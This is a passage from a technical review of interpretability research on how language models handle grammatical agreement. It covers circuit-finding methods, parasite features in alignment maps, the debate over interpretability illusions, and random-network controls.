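| Heads and whole MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLPs were consistent across examples of the same task but hardly specific to that task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. Circuits of neurons were much more task-specific, but different examples of the same task mostly selected different neurons. Sparse autoencoder latents in Gemma-2-2B gave results similar to those for neurons.

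The low consistency of neurons may not apply to the agreement circuits. Ten per cent of the neurons in these models is more than 20,000, and even Li and Subramani's smallest circuits, at 1%, had over 2,000. Most neurons in such a large set probably have tiny effects, so their ranks could easily change from one example to the next. Yao and colleagues' 18 neurons worked for new nouns and verbs, which suggests that the same few neurons matter in many sentences.

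The choice of ranking is a more serious concern when comparing circuits. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and MLPs overlapped by only 0.23, where 1 means identical, while the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. A difference between the agreement circuits of two studies can therefore come from the methods as easily as from the models.

None of the agreement studies checks specificity in this way. For Pythia-1B, one could ablate the 18 neurons and the head, then measure the damage to unrelated predictions. Sharing some components with other tasks wouldn't count against the circuit, because a noun's number also determines other choices, such as "itself" or "themselves". Lepori and colleagues found the circuits for verbs and for reflexive pronouns in the same block of GPT-2 Small. A good test would include predictions that depend on number,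 where damage is expected, and others that don't, such as the gender of a pronoun.

### Components for grammatical structure in general

Agreement could also rely on components that process sentence structure of any kind. Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025), in *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, looked for such components in six models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They wrote 18 small grammars using English, Italian and Japanese words. Half follow ordinary grammatical structure, as in "a woman reads a chapter". The other half follow rules that no human language is thought to have, mostly about word positions. In one, "doesn't" must be the fifth word, as in "a woman reads a doesn't chapter".

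The researchers gave each model ten labelled examples and had it classify a new sentence as correct or incorrect. For each grammar, they estimated which 1% of units in the attention and MLP outputs most influenced the answer. Two ordinary grammars shared significantly more of these units than an ordinary grammar and an artificial one did. Ablating the units for either type of grammar reduced accuracy mainly on that type. The separation was clearest in English and Italian. In Llama-2 and the smallest model, ablation didn't have this selective effect.

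Sankaranarayanan and colleagues replaced the English words with invented ones to check that the units don't simply respond to familiar language. The units they had found for ordinary English grammars also mattered for the invented version, so these units don't seem to depend much on meaning.

It is less certain that they respond to hierarchical structure. In the ordinary grammars, the researchers made each incorrect sentence by swapping the last two words of a correct one, so the English ones end like "a woman reads chapter a". A model could reject all of these because they end in an article, without analysing the rest of the sentence. If a model did this, the three ordinary English grammars would share units because the same shortcut works for all of them. The shortcut would also work with invented words, as long as each article always became the same invented word. Agreement errors across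 a distractor would be a better test, because in "the keys to the cabinet is" every pair of neighbouring words is acceptable on its own.

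## Negative controls: false grammatical rules and untrained networks

In a negative control, researchers apply a method where there is nothing to find. If they still find a mechanism, that finding is false, and the method's other findings may be false for the same reason. Grammar makes one kind of control possible, because researchers can write a rule that English doesn't have and check that a model doesn't follow it. Another kind uses a network with random weights, which hasn't been trained on any text.

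A false rule is a harder test than control tasks with arbitrary labels or words such as "dog" and "give", because the model represents the properties in the rule, such as gender and number, and only the connection between them is wrong.

### How gender can seem to control the verb

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues used a false rule that gives singular verbs to masculine subjects and plural verbs to feminine ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". A competent model needs the subject's gender to choose pronouns and its number to choose verbs.

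To explain how a method can still find this rule, they distinguish two kinds of direction in activation space. A discriminative direction separates inputs by some property, such as whether the subject is masculine or feminine. Moving an activation along a steering direction changes the output, for example from singular to plural verbs.

Suppose an activation has just two coordinates, gender and number. Gender is negative for masculine subjects and positive for feminine ones. The model predicts a singular verb if number is negative and a plural verb if it is positive. "The man" is at (−2, −1) and "the woman" is at (2, −1). Changing the gender coordinate alone never affects the verb.

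Now take "the man" as the base and "the woman" as the source, and swap along the direction halfway between the two axes, a = (1, 1)/√2:

f(s) · a = (2 − 1)/√2 = 1/√2

f(b) · a = (−2 − 1)/√2 = −3/√2

f* = (−2, −1) + (4/√2) a = (−2, −1) + (2, 2) = (0, 1)

The number coordinate is now positive, so the verb becomes plural. Both subjects were singular, so the change came entirely from their difference in gender, which the model doesn't use to choose the verb. The reverse swap moves "the woman" from (2, −1) to (0, −3), and the verb stays singular, as the false rule requires.

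The same kind of conversion lets DAS do better than replacing a whole activation vector. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature when it links two directions that are causally unrelated in the model.

### When a parasite feature is possible

Their main theorem concerns invertible linear maps, a wider class than the rotations that DAS normally uses. The alignment map expresses an activation in new coordinates, the experimenter swaps one of them, and the inverse map converts the result back. This gives

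f* = f(b) + (r · (f(s) − f(b))) w,

where r is the direction along which the swap reads a difference and w is the direction along which it writes the change. With a rotation, r and w are the same direction of length 1. With a general linear map they can differ, and w can be longer, which amplifies the change.

The theorem makes three assumptions:

- **Steerability:** there is a steering direction, and any activation far enough along it in either direction produces the corresponding output.
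- **Discrimination:** there is a discriminative direction, and the two classes of input lie on opposite sides of zero, each at least a minimum distance away.
- **Sufficient separation:** the two directions are not parallel. Activations of the same class are close together along the discriminative direction and well away from the steering threshold, compared with how far apart the classes are and how far a swap has to move an activation.

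The proof constructs a suitable map that reads along the discriminative direction, with w chosen so that each unit of difference moves the activation k units along the steering direction. The factor k must be small enough that a swap between two masculine subjects doesn't change the verb, but large enough that a swap between a masculine and a feminine subject always does. The separation assumption guarantees that such a k exists.

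For example, suppose that gender values lie between 2.1 and 2.5 in absolute value, number values lie between −1.2 and −0.8, and the verb is certain once number is above 0.2 or below −0.2. Two subjects of the same gender differ by at most 0.4 in gender, and their number values are at least 0.6 below the −0.2 threshold, so k must be below 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Subjects of opposite gender differ by at least 4.2 in gender, and the swap may have to raise number by 1.4, so k must be above 1.4/4.2 = 1/3. Any k between 1/3 and 1.5 works.

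A rotation leaves much less freedom. In the two-coordinate example, a single direction can change number by at most half the difference in gender. If "the man" and "the woman" were at (−2, −3) and (2, −3), the best rotation would raise number only to −1, and the verb would stay singular. A linear map with k = 1 would raise it to 1. Sutter and colleagues also prove a theorem for rotations, but it requires the classes to be farther apart.

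For a swap between two feminine subjects, the gender rule predicts "are", but the proof shows only that the output doesn't change. An unchanged output matches the rule only if the model already prefers "are" after "the woman". It doesn't, so running the model without any swap is enough to reject the rule. Parasite features are a greater danger when a proposed algorithm gives the same answers as the model on ordinary inputs.

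### The gender rule in trained models

Sutter and colleagues tested the rule on Pythia-1B, which handles both number and gender agreement well. They trained on 400 sentence pairs and tested on 50 others. In every pair, they changed the activation at the last token of the subject. They included pairs with the same gender, for which the swap was supposed to have no effect.

They compared two alignment maps at every layer. The first was an ordinary rotation, with a swap along a single direction. The second also applied an invertible linear map to the first two rotated coordinates, then swapped one of the resulting values. They measured success with CausalGym's log odds-ratio.

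The rotations aligned the false rule only weakly, while the maps with the added linear step had strong effects in many layers. A small increase in flexibility was therefore enough to make gender appear to control the verb. The result for Qwen2-1.5B was similar. The best rotation scored 2.03 and the best of the more flexible maps scored 2.83, which means they changed the odds between singular and plural verbs by factors of about 8 and 17.

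In GPT-2 Medium, however, the rotation did just as well, with a best score of 2.53 against 2.46. This result matters more for earlier work, because CausalGym and most later studies of agreement used a rotation with a single direction. Sutter and colleagues don't determine whether the rotation found a parasite feature in this model.

A high score can't be used to distinguish a parasite feature from a real variable, so the researchers examined the two coordinates that the flexible map had learned. They took activations from random test sentences, moved them to points across the plane defined by these coordinates, and recorded how far each move shifted the model towards singular or plural verbs. The plot shows where natural activations lie and which verb form each region produces.

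For the gender rule, masculine and feminine subjects formed two clusters along one diagonal, in a region where the output hardly changed. The regions for singular and plural verbs were separated along the other diagonal. The discriminative and steering directions were therefore perpendicular, and moving the activation from one gender to the other changed the verb only if it also moved along the steering direction.

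The researchers then trained the same type of map on true number agreement, where its best score was 4.3. Singular and plural subjects each lay in the region that produces verbs of the same number. The directions were not at right angles, and a single direction could be used for both.

The angle is an imperfect criterion. The linear step can stretch the plane, so a right angle in the plot may not be a right angle in the model's activations. Sutter and colleagues also note that unrelated directions need not be orthogonal. The position of the natural activations is more informative, because stretching can't move a cluster from one output region to another. But this comparison is easy for the gender rule, since every test sentence had a singular subject.

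### The dispute over inactive directions

An earlier exchange concerned a similar problem but didn't involve a rule known to be false. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a successful swap can create a pathway instead of revealing one. They say this can happen when the swapped direction combines a disconnected direction, which differs between inputs but can't affect the output, with a dormant direction, which could affect the output but has the same value for all inputs.

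They illustrate this with a network that has one input x and three hidden units:

| Hidden unit | Value | Weight in the output | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | 0 | Disconnected |
| B | 0 | 2 | Dormant |
| C | x | 1 | Carries the signal |

The output always equals x. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping along the direction halfway between A and B changes the hidden values (A, B, C) from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5, although unit C still has its original value.

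Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on the task of completing a sentence with a recipient's name. The MLP they examined compresses 3,072 neurons into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space are disconnected from its output. They used DAS to find a direction in the MLP that represents which name came first, then removed the disconnected part of that direction and repeated the swap. They did the same in the residual stream, where earlier circuit analysis suggested the model really carries this information.

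| Location | Preference removed, full direction | Preference removed, without the disconnected part | Answers changed, full direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | 4.2% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 74.8% |

The preference percentages measure how much of the model's preference for the correct name disappeared. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average. In the MLP, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part. Replacing the entire MLP activation didn't weaken the preference, so the MLP probably doesn't normally supply the information.

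Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later parts of the network ignore, so a faithful representation can extend into those directions. If so, a test that removes this disconnected part could reject a genuine finding.

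Their example is unit C in the small network. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping using only the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the unit that carries the signal appears to fail.

The swap formula requires a direction of length 1, but the remainder from this calculation is shorter. Once it is rescaled, the swap gives 5 and unit C passes. The misleading direction between A and B also passes, because only one direction can affect the output of a single-output network, and removing the disconnected part always leaves that direction. We therefore can't tell from this small network whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction between the network's directions artificial.

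The MLP result is better evidence, though Wu and colleagues regard a swap that changes only 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, not as a false discovery. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one decision, so removing nearly half of the preference is a substantial effect even if the answer stays the same. Both points are reasonable. Researchers who judge success by changed answers would have ignored this direction, but those who use a graded score such as the log odds-ratio might not have.

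Wu and colleagues make a stronger objection to another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only produce the desired answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

This disagreement is partly about what "faithful" means, since that affects whether a representation may include a disconnected direction. The gender rule avoids that part because English verbs don't agree in gender under any definition. The gender direction also needn't be disconnected, since the model can use it for pronouns, so removing the disconnected part of a learned direction could leave a parasite feature intact. Sutter and colleagues accordingly treat the illusions in Makelov and colleagues' paper as a special case.

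### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

The linear maps in these experiments can only rotate and stretch the activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently flexible nonlinear map can align any algorithm with any network that solves the same task.

The result depends mainly on two assumptions. Every input must produce a different activation at each layer, and every possible output must be reachable from some activation at that layer. An unrestricted map can then use the activation to identify the input, look up what the algorithm would do after a swap, and return an activation that gives this answer. The map therefore does all of the algorithm's computation. The other assumptions are that the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text, and that the network has enough parts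 to match the algorithm's steps.

The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, but they also tested networks with random weights. They used reversible neural networks as alignment maps and measured how often the model's output after a swap matched the algorithm's. On a task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, the outputs matched over 80% of the time in a small random network. On the task with recipients' names, they matched almost 100% of the time in randomly initialized Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters.

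The two smallest Pythia models can't do this task even after training, yet the researchers could align the algorithm with them too. The largest model began to improve only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect alignment at every step, including before training. The method was evidently measuring what the map could do with the activations.

This is the dilemma in the paper's title. Linear maps may miss information that a network represents nonlinearly, but unrestricted maps can find any algorithm. Researchers have no agreed way to decide how much flexibility is justified, and they faced the same problem with powerful probes.

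Linear maps followed the models' performance much more closely, reaching high alignment only late in training. Sutter, Minder and colleagues find this intuitively reassuring but say they can't justify the intuition formally. The linear maps' scores also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy on the task.

### What protects a plausible finding

These results don't mean that researchers are likely to publish false grammatical rules. No linguist would propose that gender determines verb number, and Sutter and colleagues call the existence of this parasite feature benign. Most intervention studies of agreement also start with a rule that the model demonstrably follows, and they use a single direction rather than a flexible map.

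Held-out tests reduce the risk further, especially if the examples contain new words. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their nonlinear map did poorly on the test names. It had learned something about the training names instead of a general way to represent the order of names.

But a parasite feature can pass a test on new words, because its two directions may both be real and general. Sutter and colleagues showed this with sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". They trained a map to make Llama-3.1-8B's judgement of sentiment depend on whether the subject was food or entertainment. The map also worked on nouns and adjectives absent from training, where swaps between the two topics changed the odds by a factor of about 37. Swaps within a topic also had an unintended effect, so the imitation was imperfect.

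Transfer between languages is good evidence against memorized English words but weaker evidence against parasite features, because if languages share a gender direction and a number direction, a combination of the two might transfer as well.

Ablation is another check. In two-digit addition, where carrying the one is a plausible variable, a flexible map passed the swap test in Llama-3.1-8B, but removing the two dimensions it used lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. By contrast, ablating the direction that DAS found in Pythia-1B's main agreement head removed 71% of the model's preference for the correct verb. A small loss isn't conclusive, because other components can compensate, but a large and specific loss is hard to explain unless the model uses the direction.

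Checking for unnatural activations is less reliable here. In the small network, the swap gave unit B a value it never has on ordinary inputs. A swap based on the gender rule uses a number direction that is active in normal sentences with plural subjects, so the edited activation may look fairly ordinary even though it is wrong for this sentence.

### Networks that have learned nothing

An untrained network can serve as a control even when nobody can come up with a suitable false rule. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained top-k sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They randomized the language model itself, whereas Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the autoencoder.

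Each latent's score measured how well a language model's description of it predicted which words activated it. The scores for trained and random networks were often similar, particularly in the larger models, and differed more clearly in the smallest one.

Another control suggests why. Giving every occurrence of a word a new random embedding reduced the scores almost to chance. An ordinary random network gives "keys" the same embedding every time, and its random layers preserve enough of that embedding for an autoencoder to find a latent that responds to the word. A description of this latent can be perfectly accurate even though the network was never trained.

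Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained from random networks by measuring how many different tokens activated each latent. Latents in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random models mostly remained specific to one or a few. The researchers conclude only that a high average score for descriptions doesn't show that the latents reflect learned computation, not that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models.

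This matters for part-of-speech latents because a random network could supply latents that each respond to one word, such as "the". Repeating Bondielli and colleagues' analysis on a randomized Llama would show how much of the match they found requires training. This objection applies less to plural latents that change the verb, since a random network doesn't make verbs agree with their subjects.

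Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, propose making such comparisons a standard statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A common type of analysis found areas that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

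They produced a similar result with a randomly initialized BERT. Using 300 sentences from film reviews, they found activation components that correlated significantly with whether a review was positive, and a probe that predicted this better than chance. A standard correction would remove the correlations. Results that are well above chance but no better than those from a random network are harder cases, because chance, the usual baseline, is the wrong one for them.

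The proposed remedy is to run the complete analysis on many null networks and compare the trained network's score with theirs. If it beats all of 20 null networks, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Randomizing all the weights shows how much of the score comes from the words and the architecture, while randomizing one block shows whether the score depends on what that block learned.

A partly trained model would be an especially useful control for subject-verb agreement. At training step 512, the Pythia models that Yao and colleagues studied had already learned from a good deal of text but still preferred singular verbs whatever the subject. This behaviour would contradict any method that reported a working agreement mechanism at that step. Unlike a fully random network, such a model may already represent which nouns are plural, so using it as a control would isolate the connection between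 noun and verb.

Méloux and colleagues consider outperforming random networks a weak test. Several incompatible explanations may pass it, in which case the researchers recommend reporting all of them instead of choosing one, along with the uncertainty from different samples and random seeds. The gender rule depends on directions for gender and number that a model learns from text, so it could easily score higher in a trained model than in random ones and still be false.
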